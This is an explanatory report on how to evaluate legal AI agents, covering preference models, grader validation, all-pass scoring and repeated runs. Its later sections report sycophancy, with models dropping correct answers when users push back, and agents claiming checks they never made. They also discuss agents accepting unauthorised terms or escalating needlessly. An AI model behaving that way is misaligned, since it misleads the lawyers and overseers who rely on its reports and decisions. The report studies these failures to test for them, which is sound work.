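Suppose lawyers prefer note A in 15 of 20 comparisons, or 75%. The odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, so the difference between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. By convention the scores add to zero, so A scores 0.55 and B scores −0.55. Putting these into the formula gives 1.73 ÷ (1.73 + 0.58), or 75%.

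With two items, the model gives the same information as the win rate, but with three or more it can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose lawyers also prefer B to a third note, C, in 60% of comparisons, so the odds of B beating C are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these by the 3 to 1 odds of A beating B, and predicts that A would beat C by 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time.

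The scores are only relative. Adding 5 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged, so a high score does not show that a note is good enough to send. The scores can also fail to show that the lawyers are divided. If half the lawyers always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, both notes score zero, just as they would if every lawyer tossed a coin.

### Rubrics and comparisons on the same tasks

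Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 of them transactional and 14 from litigation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses, 50 to each task at each of three quality levels. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate quality on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. A method succeeds if its results rank the three levels in the intended order.

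The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the researchers recruited the rest through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one piece of work at each level and either scored all three against an expert's rubric or compared the three possible pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The latest version of the dataset, from November 2026, contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

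| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Average win rate of the higher-quality work | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled results for a task matched the intended order exactly, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The win rate is the share of individual judgements that favoured the work at the higher level, with ties counting as half, and guessing would give 0.5.

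The win rate and the rank correlation differ so much for comparisons because pooling votes removes much of the individual error. Each pair of quality levels within a task received 17 votes on average. If 17 lawyers voted independently and each was right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A company that can afford only one or two lawyers should therefore expect reliability closer to the win rate than to the rank correlation.

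Pooling did not help the rubrics in the same way. The average rubric scores put the better level first in only 53–60% of tasks, depending on which levels the researchers compared. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the two pieces of work had earned the same number of points. Some rubrics were also very short, including one with only two criteria, which can hardly separate three levels of quality. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubric scoring in general, and Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might do better.

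The time saving also depends on how many pieces of work the evaluator needs to rank. Three pieces need three scores or three comparisons, but ten pieces need ten scores or, if every pair is compared, 45 comparisons. At the median times, a lawyer would spend 47 minutes scoring the ten pieces and 86 minutes comparing every pair. Comparison stays faster only if the evaluator skips some pairs and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the missing results.

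More experienced lawyers were less likely to choose the work that the researchers intended to be better. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose it in about 74% of comparisons, and those with at least twenty years chose it in 56%. Senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may value something the prompts did not vary. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because the prompts, not lawyers, set the intended order.

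### How much length explains

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-quality work was also longer, so a judge could have identified it almost every time by picking the longer document without reading either.

To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

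The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and everything else, Q. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, and the excellent document would win about 57% of comparisons if both documents were the same length.

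That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length. The calculation also assumes that regenerating the weaker document changed only its length, but the longer version may have contained more useful analysis. Lawyers could reasonably prefer a longer memo if it covers exceptions that a shorter one omits. The researchers ran the test only on comparisons, so it does not show how much length affected the rubric scores.

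If lawyers prefer longer answers, that preference would be especially harmful in a test of escalation notes, because a general counsel with nine decisions to make needs short notes. The evaluator can set a word limit for the notes. To check for the preference, the evaluator can also take some pairs, shorten the longer note and lengthen the shorter one, and ask lawyers to judge them again.

### Combining the two methods

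Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics, because a rubric shows which criteria the work failed. They suggest giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons, or inferring a better rubric from the comparisons.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses rubrics to build the comparisons. Legal annotators write a rubric for each task, and a program or a language model scores the candidate responses. The researchers keep a pair only if the better response ranks in the top half and its score is at least 10% higher than the other's. An annotator then checks the preference against the rubric.

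This makes each preference easy to explain, but the minimum gap excludes close cases, where lawyers' judgement would add the most. The annotator also uses the same rubric that produced the scores. If the rubric doesn't cover whether a note opens with the decision, the final preference may not reflect it.

For escalation, an evaluator could first use pass-or-fail criteria to check whether the agent asked the right person and waited for an answer. Lawyers could then choose between the notes from agents that passed and give a one-line reason for each choice. If several lawyers give the same reason, the evaluator can turn it into a criterion for the next test.

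### Separate results for each lawyer

Pooling preferences assumes that lawyers broadly want the same thing, which Guha disputes for much legal work. Because *LegalBench2* collects several lawyers' preferences on each task, it could also produce a separate leaderboard for each lawyer. Its tasks include transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid and arbitration.

Suppose three lawyers each compare agents E and F on the same 20 drafting tasks.

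| | Prefers E | Prefers F |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | 16 | 4 |
| Second lawyer | 15 | 5 |
| Third lawyer | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 24 |

Overall, the lawyers preferred E to F by 60% to 40%, but no individual lawyer's preferences were split that way. Two clearly prefer E and one clearly prefers F. If the third lawyer will supervise the agent, F may be the better purchase. However, each lawyer made only 20 comparisons, so the first lawyer's 80% preference for E is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

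A personal leaderboard suits drafting and presentation. It should not cover authority, because one lawyer's preference for agents that accept low caps without asking does not change who may approve those caps.

The LegalBench V2 project page describes a further use, testing LLM graders. The grader is given a task and two responses and has to pick the one an expert lawyer would prefer. Pairs of responses written by lawyers are a particular priority, and would show whether a grader can judge human work as well as AI output. Guha's abstract of September 2026 gives neither results nor the number of tasks or lawyers involved. No full paper or dataset appears to have followed by November.

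### When professors preferred AI answers

Blinded studies can also compare AI work with human work. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) invited all 60 US professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40 covering cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts and policy.

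Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at a similar length. NotebookLM could also consult the casebook. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. Each time, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, and they could flag either one as harmful to learning.

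The AI answers won 75% of comparisons with professors' answers. Judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. The professors' results varied widely, with one winning 51% of comparisons with the AI systems and another winning 3%.

The study compares AI answers with quick human ones. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. The participants came disproportionately from highly ranked law schools. Their preferences do not show that students would learn more from the AI answers. The task did not involve a client, a file of documents or a decision to hand over. Guha and Nyarko co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for the preference methods they advocate elsewhere.

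Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because those who judged the same pair of answers agreed more often than their shared preference for AI answers would explain. They agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on both doctrine and hypotheticals.

A rough check suggests the evidence that judges share a standard is stronger for policy than for hypotheticals. If two judges each picked Gemini's answer about 75% of the time without considering its quality, they would agree on 62% of pairs by chance, both picking it on 56% and both rejecting it on 6%. The 65% agreement on hypotheticals, which most resemble advice to a client, is only slightly higher.

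### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Chance agreement is also a problem when lawyers label decision points, because most points in an ordinary contract do not need escalation. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two lawyers review the same 100 decision points, a kappa of 1 means they agree on all of them, and a kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as would be expected by chance.

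| | Second lawyer escalates | Second lawyer acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer escalates | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First lawyer acts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The lawyers agree on 12 + 72 = 84 points. Each escalates 20% of the time, so by chance they would both escalate 4% of points (0.2 × 0.2) and both act on 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means the lawyers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

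The table also shows that at least one lawyer would escalate 28 of the points, but both would escalate only 12. An evaluator who reported only the 84% agreement would hide that these lawyers have quite different ideas about when to escalate.

Kappa depends on the share of points that the lawyers escalate. If each lawyer escalated only 5 of the 100 points, and 2 of those were the same, they would agree on 94 points, but kappa would fall to 0.37. The evaluator should therefore publish the whole table beside the kappa value, and calculate kappa separately for the balanced and realistic tests. A high kappa does not show that the labels are right, because two lawyers can misread a playbook in the same way.

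### Separating mistakes from reasonable differences

When lawyers disagree on a label, the evaluator needs to know why before keeping, changing or dropping it. Each lawyer should decide alone and record a short reason, along with the passage in the file that supports it. The table gives four results that a panel of five might produce for the supplier contract.

| Decision point | First votes | What explains the split | Reference label |
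|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 liability cap, after an email raised the monthly fee to $22,000 | 3 act, 2 escalate | Three lawyers missed the email | Escalate |
| Service credits of 8%, when the agent may settle between 7% and 10% | 4 act, 1 escalates | One lawyer followed the custom of a previous firm | Act |
| Notice address moved abroad | 3 escalate, 2 act | The playbook is unclear about which countries need approval | None until the company clarifies the playbook |
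| Slightly unclear definition of "affiliate" | 3 escalate, 2 act | All five read the same documents but differ on how much doubt justifies an interruption | Either |

A majority vote on the liability cap would have produced the wrong label. The evaluator should show the three lawyers the email and let them vote again, but keep the first votes, because they show how easily a competent reader misses the fact. Disagreement about authority, as with the notice address, usually means the written standard is incomplete. The company has to settle that question itself, because the lawyers' votes don't determine what the agent has permission to do.

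The lawyers' disagreement over the definition of "affiliate" is a reasonable difference, so an agent should lose no marks for either escalating the point or deciding it. It would still fail if it escalated to the wrong person or acted on a reading that none of the five lawyers could defend. The evaluator should leave reasonable differences out of the counts of missed and needless escalations and report separately how often the agent escalated them. That figure shows whether the agent is more cautious than the lawyers it will work with.

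Another option is to give the agent credit in proportion to the votes, so that escalating earns 0.6 points and acting earns 0.4. This keeps the spread of opinion in the score, but it marks down a choice that two competent lawyers would have made. It would also give the wrong result for the liability cap, where three careless votes would have earned the agent 0.6 points for an unauthorised acceptance.

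A small panel can hide a division among lawyers. If lawyers as a whole were evenly split on a question, a panel of five would vote 5–0 or 4–1 in 37.5% of cases. The evaluator should therefore record the exact vote on each point and read a lone dissenter's reason before treating the matter as settled.

All the lawyers also need to judge some of the same pairs or decision points. In 66.2% of cases in *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others who compared the same two quality levels on the same task. But the lawyers generally saw different versions of the work, and more than one lawyer judged the exact same pair in only three comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the lawyers and how much from the documents.

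### Validating an LLM grader

Lawyers cannot score every run of every agent, so most evaluators eventually use an LLM grader. Evaluators first need to compare the grader's scores with lawyers' scores on a sample of the same kind of work.

The grader that Drozdov and colleagues checked for *Legal Research Bench* was one of three candidates. The table compares each candidate's verdicts with the majority verdicts of three attorneys on the same 341 rubric items, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. A wrong pass is an item that the grader passed and the majority failed, and a wrong fail is the reverse.

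| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

The researchers chose GPT-5.4 despite Gemini's slightly higher kappa, because its errors were more evenly balanced and its overall pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. Under all-pass scoring, a grader that is too strict on single items can fail a large share of good answers. An evaluator might still prefer Gemini's stricter grading for a criterion about authority, because a wrong pass hides a breach, while a lawyer can check a wrong fail in a few minutes.

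The attorneys' agreement rate of 83.4% is ambiguous. The paper's text describes it as agreement with the majority, but its results table describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If the table is right, all three attorneys agreed on about 75% of items, and each agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4's agreement with a single attorney could be between 79% and 87%, depending on how many of its errors were on items that divided the attorneys. It may therefore agree with an attorney slightly more or slightly less often than another attorney would.

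Salinas and colleagues used a fairer comparison to test Llama-4 Maverick as a judge. They removed one professor's votes, found the majority among the others, and measured how often that professor and the model each matched it on the same pairs. They repeated this for all 16 professors, and the model matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did.

The professors preferred the AI answer in about three-quarters of human–AI comparisons, so a program that always picked the AI answer would also match many of their majorities. Even in a fair comparison, an evaluator should report that program's score, just as a test of escalation should report the score of an agent that always escalates. For pairwise graders, the evaluator should also swap the order of the two responses, because LLM judges can favour a response for its position. They can also favour longer answers and answers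 from their own model family.

A grader that agrees with lawyers on objective criteria may not share their judgement. In *Legal Research Bench*, attorneys had already decided what a correct answer must contain, so the grader only had to look for it. A grader comparing two drafts has to decide for itself what matters and how much.

Both studies included GPT-5.4. It matched attorneys on 87.4% of the research criteria, but the average rank correlation between its ordering of the *JudgmentBench* quality levels and the lawyers' ordering was only 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. The size of the difference means little, because a percentage and a correlation are on different scales and the lawyers' own rubric scores were noisy. Still, an evaluator could not have predicted the low correlations from the first result alone.

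A grader can also match the intended quality ranking more often than lawyers do without sharing their preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-quality work in 89.0% of comparisons, while the lawyers chose it in 66.9%. The model may have judged the substance better, or it may have responded more consistently to length and style. Evaluators should validate a grader against the lawyers' own choices, including on pairs where the better document is shorter.

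Penalties need to be checked separately. When GPT-5.4 applied the *JudgmentBench* rubrics, it deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent work and 1.9 from intermediate work. It scored the excellent work higher in only 37% of tasks, but Yang and colleagues found that ignoring its deductions raised this to 83%. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference. An escalation test that deducts points for unauthorised concessions could have the same problem if the grader penalises harmless passages.

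The validation sample must also contain enough decisions about escalation. If only 20 of 341 criteria concerned approval, a grader could get all 20 wrong and still agree with lawyers on 94% of the criteria. An evaluator should calculate agreement separately for criteria about authority, missing facts and priorities.

### Comparing agents with human lawyers

An agent's errors are easier to interpret when compared with those of lawyers doing the same work. In a 2025 drafting study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, lawyers produced reliable drafts only 56.7% of the time. The study predates the current models, but it shows that a human baseline can be far from perfect.

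An average can also hide large differences between people. In the study of law professors, the share of answers that judges flagged as harmful ranged from 1% for one professor to nearly 40% for another. An agent that beats the average may still be much worse than the person it would replace, so an evaluator should publish the range alongside the average.

Neither study measured escalation, and there appears to be no published baseline for how often lawyers escalate the right decisions in legal work. Such a baseline has to show whether lawyers notice without being prompted that a decision needs escalation. Lawyers' labels cannot show this, because a lawyer who labels a point has already been told to consider whether it needs escalation.

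A company could compare the agent with lawyers by giving several associates the same test matters, playbook and ways of contacting the general counsel. It should ask the associates to review each contract without mentioning that the test concerns escalation. Graders should then score the associates' work and the agent's without knowing which is which. The lawyers who set the reference labels cannot be among those tested, since they already know the answers.

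The sample also has to be large enough to support a comparison. If an associate escalates 34 of the 40 decisions that require it and the agent escalates 36, the difference of two could easily be chance. The company should also allow the time its lawyers normally have, because an associate who has three minutes for a forty-clause contract will miss approval limits that the same person would find in an afternoon.

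## Testing complete work, repeated runs and resistance to pressure

Suppose an agent reviews the supplier contract once, escalates the low liability cap and scores 90% on the rubric. The general counsel still has reasons to hesitate. The missing 10% might include another term that only she could approve, so she also needs to know how often the agent gets everything right. The agent might accept the same cap if it reviewed the contract again, which only repeated runs would reveal. It might also drop a correct escalation as soon as the manager running the deal objected, so an evaluator has to test how the agent responds to disagreement when it is right.

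### Why all-pass scores are so low

Partial-credit scoring measures the share of criteria that a piece of work meets, while all-pass scoring requires the work to meet all of them. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of nine independent criteria, its chance of meeting all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. As the table shows, that chance falls to about 5% with 57 criteria, the number in Harvey's change-of-control task.

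| Chance of meeting each criterion | All 9 criteria | All 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 5% |
| 99% | 91% | 56% |

All-pass scores from rubrics of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and a designer can lower every agent's score by adding minor criteria. In Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues found that the average pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with thirteen or more, though questions with longer rubrics may also be harder.

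Criteria in real tasks are rarely independent, because an agent that overlooks one document fails every criterion that depends on it. Suppose two agents each complete ten tasks with ten criteria per task, and each misses ten criteria in total. One agent misses one criterion on every task, so it passes no tasks. The other misses all ten criteria on one task, perhaps because it never opened the main contract, and passes the other nine tasks. Both get 90% partial credit, but their all-pass scores are 0% and 90%.

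### Results on Legal Research Bench

Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions, spending about four attorney-hours on each. For every question, they listed the criteria a correct answer had to meet, 9.4 on average, and weighted each criterion from 1 to 3, giving a 3 to the central legal conclusion. An answer also fails if any web address it cites is invalid or does not lead to the authority claimed. The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question.

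Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, including these six:

| Model | All-pass score | Weighted partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% |

Partial credit makes the models look much more alike. DeepSeek's partial-credit score was only 4.5 points below that of Opus 4.8, but it fully answered little more than half as many questions. Small differences in the all-pass score are unreliable. When the researchers compared each model with the next in the ranking, chance could easily explain all but two of the twelve gaps.

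If Opus 4.8 had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet them all on 24% of questions. Its actual score of 42.9% suggests that its misses cluster on certain questions. The comparison is rough because the rubrics vary in length and credit is weighted.

About 41% of all failures involved a criterion with the highest weight. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the check on its sources.

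Some questions required the agent to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. The 13 models together passed 20.4% of these, compared with 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on them, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for rubric length and the number of sources. A lawyer would often want to see such questions, but the benchmark does not measure whether an agent would refer them to one.

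Scores have since risen. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Drozdov and colleagues' live leaderboard with 55.8%. The leaderboard uses only the 208 private test questions, but Opus 4.8 scores 43.8% on those, so easier questions do not explain the improvement. Questions with conflicting authorities remain the hardest category.

### How scores on Harvey's benchmark have changed

When Grupen and colleagues published the first results for LAB in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of a private set of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% overall but did best in the group of practice areas that covers regulated industries. A company should therefore test agents on its own kind of work before relying on an overall ranking.

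Two outside organisations now run the private tasks. One is Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) reported that 13 of 28 models passed no tasks. The company's current leaderboard, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The other organisation, Vals AI, keeps closer to Harvey's own tools and grading.

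| Results | Best model | All-pass score | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, models up to November | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |
| Vals AI, 19 November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the tools, graders and scoring rules differ. Comparing two models on the same leaderboard is safer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. From the first model to the second, scores rose from 8.6% to 15.0% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and from 7.1% to 16.3% on the Vals AI leaderboard. Scores on complete legal tasks are therefore rising quickly, but the best model still fails almost three-quarters of the tasks.

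The hallucination check catches faults that no rubric writer anticipated. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen listed by Artificial Analysis, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. An evaluator could treat authority the same way. If an agent committed the company to any term outside its limits, the work would earn nothing, even if no criterion mentioned that term.

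### The value of an imperfect draft

All-pass scoring may understate how useful an agent is to a lawyer who will revise its work anyway. Grupen and colleagues reject partial credit because a single missed risk can matter, but their change-of-control task asks for a draft ready for review. A report that meets 56 of the 57 criteria could save an associate most of a day. Artificial Analysis partly answers this objection by also publishing a near-pass rate, which counts work that misses at most one or two criteria.

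A draft's value depends on how easily the lawyer can find its faults. A blank signing date is obvious, but if the report omits one customer's right to end its contract, nothing on the page reveals the gap, and the lawyer may have to reread all the contracts to find it. Drozdov and colleagues therefore maintain that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one.

Neither benchmark measures how long lawyers take to revise the drafts or which errors they miss. An evaluator could measure both by giving some lawyers the agent's draft and asking others to write the report from scratch. Suppose the first group finishes in two hours and the second in five, but 20% of the revised reports omit a serious risk, compared with 10% of those written from scratch. Neither an all-pass score nor partial credit would show that the draft saved three hours but doubled the rate of serious omissions.

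Without such a trial, the evaluator can apply the all-pass rule to criteria where a reviewer would struggle to notice a failure, such as those on authority and missing facts, and give partial credit for the rest. Even this shorter list is hard to pass in full. If a contract contains four terms that need approval and the agent has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, it will catch all four in only 81% of such contracts.

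### Running the same matter several times

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and over a long task a small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can change the result. If an agent succeeds in a share p of independent runs, its chance of succeeding in every one of k runs is:

chance of success every time = pᵏ

At 80% per run, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

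Some benchmarks instead count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds, as HiL-Bench does with three attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would pass with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. This measure suits a programmer who can run automated tests and keep the version that works, but not a company that runs its agent only once on each contract.

An agent's average success rate over many matters does not show how reliable it is on each one. Suppose agents G and H both succeed in 80% of runs on ten matters. G always succeeds on the same eight and always fails on the other two, while H has an 80% chance of success on every matter. Over five runs, G succeeds every time on 80% of the matters, while H can be expected to do so on about 33%. A lawyer can learn which matters not to give G, but has to check all of H's work because H could fail on any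 matter.

The evaluator should therefore calculate reliability for each matter before averaging. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

estimated chance of success every time = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the result is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overstates reliability on average because the observed rate is an estimate.

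Escalation decisions need repeated runs because one correct escalation shows that the agent can recognise a limit, but a company needs it to do so every time. An agent that escalates 95% of low caps would accept about five of every 100 contracts that contain one, and its chance of catching all 100 is only 0.6%. Repeated runs also expose guessing, because an agent that chose at random would get a matched pair right 25% of the time in a single run but only 0.1% of the time in all five runs.

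How often an agent fails also helps to explain why. If it accepts the eleven-month cap in all 20 runs, it has probably misread the playbook or missed the monthly fee. If it accepts the cap in eight runs and escalates in twelve, it can find and apply the rule but does so unreliably. Better instructions may fix a consistent mistake, but an intermittent one may need a program that compares every cap with the limit.

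Published legal results provide little evidence about reliability across repeated runs. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question once, so their margins of error reflect the choice of questions but not variation between runs. Grupen and colleagues graded each run several times with different models, which reduces the effect of any one grader's errors but doesn't show whether the agent would produce the same work again. There appears to be no published figure for how consistently legal agents make escalation decisions.

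Running the same matters more times cannot replace testing more matters. In Legal Research Bench, different models tended to pass or fail the same questions, so 13 answers to one question gave about as much information about the overall pass rate as two answers to unrelated questions. Repeated answers from a single model would probably pass or fail together at least as often. With a budget of 400 runs, an evaluator would usually learn more from 80 matters run five times each than from 20 matters run 20 times each.

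### When the user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) attributes it to training on human feedback, which can unintentionally reward agreement over truth. Most legal benchmarks would not detect it because nobody disputes the agent's answer during the test.

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026) tests resistance to pressure directly, using 180 questions that focus on US law. Some came from LegalBench and collections of contract clauses. Others were new questions in the style of the US bar exam or invented scenarios. In a three-phase protocol, the researchers compared the models' first answers with their answers after pressure that had no legal support, such as simple disagreement or a claim to be an attorney.

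Across 6,305 interactions in the second phase, the models abandoned correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On four-option questions, they adopted the wrong answer the researchers had planted in 49.6% of cases.

Models' initial accuracy did not usefully predict which ones would give way under pressure. Initial accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 68.9%, but scores on the researchers' sycophancy index, where lower is better, ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. Because the range of accuracy was so narrow, the study cannot show whether a much more accurate model would hold its position better.

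Resistance to one kind of pressure was also a poor predictor of resistance to another. The model that best withstood claims of an attorney's authority changed its answer on 70.7% of items after simple disagreement. The model with the second-best score on the index, which gives extra weight to claims of authority, kept its answer through a series of challenges on fewer than 7% of items. An evaluator who tested only whether an agent defers to someone claiming to be a lawyer could approve one that gives in when a manager disagrees twice.

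The study measures answers to legal questions, not actions. Under pressure, an agent might abandon a correct reading of a clause but still refuse to send an unauthorised acceptance, or it might keep the correct reading and send the acceptance anyway. A test of escalation therefore has to put pressure on the agent's decision to act or escalate.

A user can also influence an agent without disagreeing with it. *DLawBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, counts it as sycophancy when a model builds a legal case on the client's unchecked account. A dismissed employee who writes "my employer obviously discriminated against me" has already suggested the answer. For the supplier contract, an evaluator could run the same file twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction that calls the cap "standard", and compare the decisions.

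### Yielding to pressure and revising for a good reason

An agent that never changed its mind would resist all pressure but would also ignore corrections. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines the sycophancy rate as the share of trials in which the second answer differs from the first:

sycophancy rate = changed answers ÷ all trials

That formula is easy to apply, but it counts a sensible correction as a fault. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) separates changes towards a correct answer from changes towards a wrong one. This is better, but it still depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent that had wrongly accepted the cap might reverse itself just because the manager sounded annoyed. The result would be right, but the agent would probably have reversed a correct decision as readily.

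The evaluator therefore needs to vary the reason for the objection. Suppose the agent has correctly referred the $220,000 cap to the general counsel because it covers only eleven months of the $20,000 monthly fee. The manager then responds in one of five ways.

| Manager's response | What it changes | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Says the agent is wrong | Nothing | Keep the escalation |
| Says that she is a qualified lawyer | Nothing, because the playbook requires the general counsel's approval | Keep the escalation |
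| Argues convincingly that the supplier poses little risk | The case for accepting the cap, but not who decides | Keep the escalation and pass on the argument |
| Supplies a signed amendment that cuts the fee to $18,000 a month | The cap now covers 12.2 months' fees | Accept the cap |
| Points to the general counsel's approval in the message log | The general counsel has made the decision | Check the log and accept the cap |

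The third response distinguishes this kind of legal work from a quiz. A good argument should change an agent's opinion on a point of law, but it cannot give the agent authority it lacks.

The evaluator can then report how often the agent kept a correct decision after an unsupported objection and how often it changed a wrong one after a valid correction. An agent that never changes its decision scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and an agent that always gives way scores the reverse.

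An evaluation also needs to check whether an agent accepts arguments that sound good but are wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it arrived as a follow-up than when they saw both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback swayed the models more than formal criticism. An evaluator can use the side-by-side version as a control. If an agent rejects the manager's argument there but accepts it in conversation, the conversational format probably caused the change.

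### What a record of the agent's steps adds

Suppose two agents both accept a $240,000 cap, which the playbook allows. One opened the order form, found the monthly fee and calculated that the cap covered twelve months. The other never opened the playbook. Their redlines are identical and both pass, but the second agent would probably have accepted $220,000 as well. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a record of the files each agent opened, the searches it ran and the messages it sent.

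Agents often make errors on the way to a correct answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. An LLM grader checked the full record of each run for 27 types of error, such as inventing a statute or misreading a search result. When agents answered objective questions correctly, on average 68% of the records contained at least one substantive legal error, and 37% contained at least one error in how the agent planned, remembered or used its tools. The second figure ranged from 7% to 85% across the systems.

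These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. The researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six other models had each failed it four times, and a record with one small error counted the same as a record with ten. An evaluator should inspect the errors that could have changed the decision before drawing conclusions from the total.

Records also help explain wrong answers. Drozdov and colleagues compared the models on one question about a company that leased defective refrigerated trailers. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met every criterion, but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the database of court opinions and earned 76% of the credit. All three failed under all-pass scoring, though each would need a different remedy. Kimi K2.6 searched at length across the whole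 benchmark, averaging 112 tool calls per question, but passed only 15.5% of the questions.

The grader should check that the agent looked up the approval limit before accepting the cap. It should not require a fixed sequence of steps, since a competent lawyer might read the playbook before or after the contract. It should also give more weight to the agent's actions than to the agent's own account, because an agent can write that it checked the playbook without having opened the file.

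Grupen and colleagues used LAB's records to look for agent behaviours associated with success. Runs in which the agent checked its draft and then changed it had all-pass scores 1.5 percentage points higher on average. Runs in which it drafted without checking afterwards scored 1.2 points lower. The 1.5-point difference is substantial, given that the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks.

The link between revision and higher scores is a correlation, because the researchers observed which agents revised their work rather than assigning some to revise. Opus 4.7, the highest-scoring model, also corrected itself most visibly, so greater ability may explain both the revision and the score. The type of task could also matter, if the tasks agents were already likely to pass are easier to check and correct.

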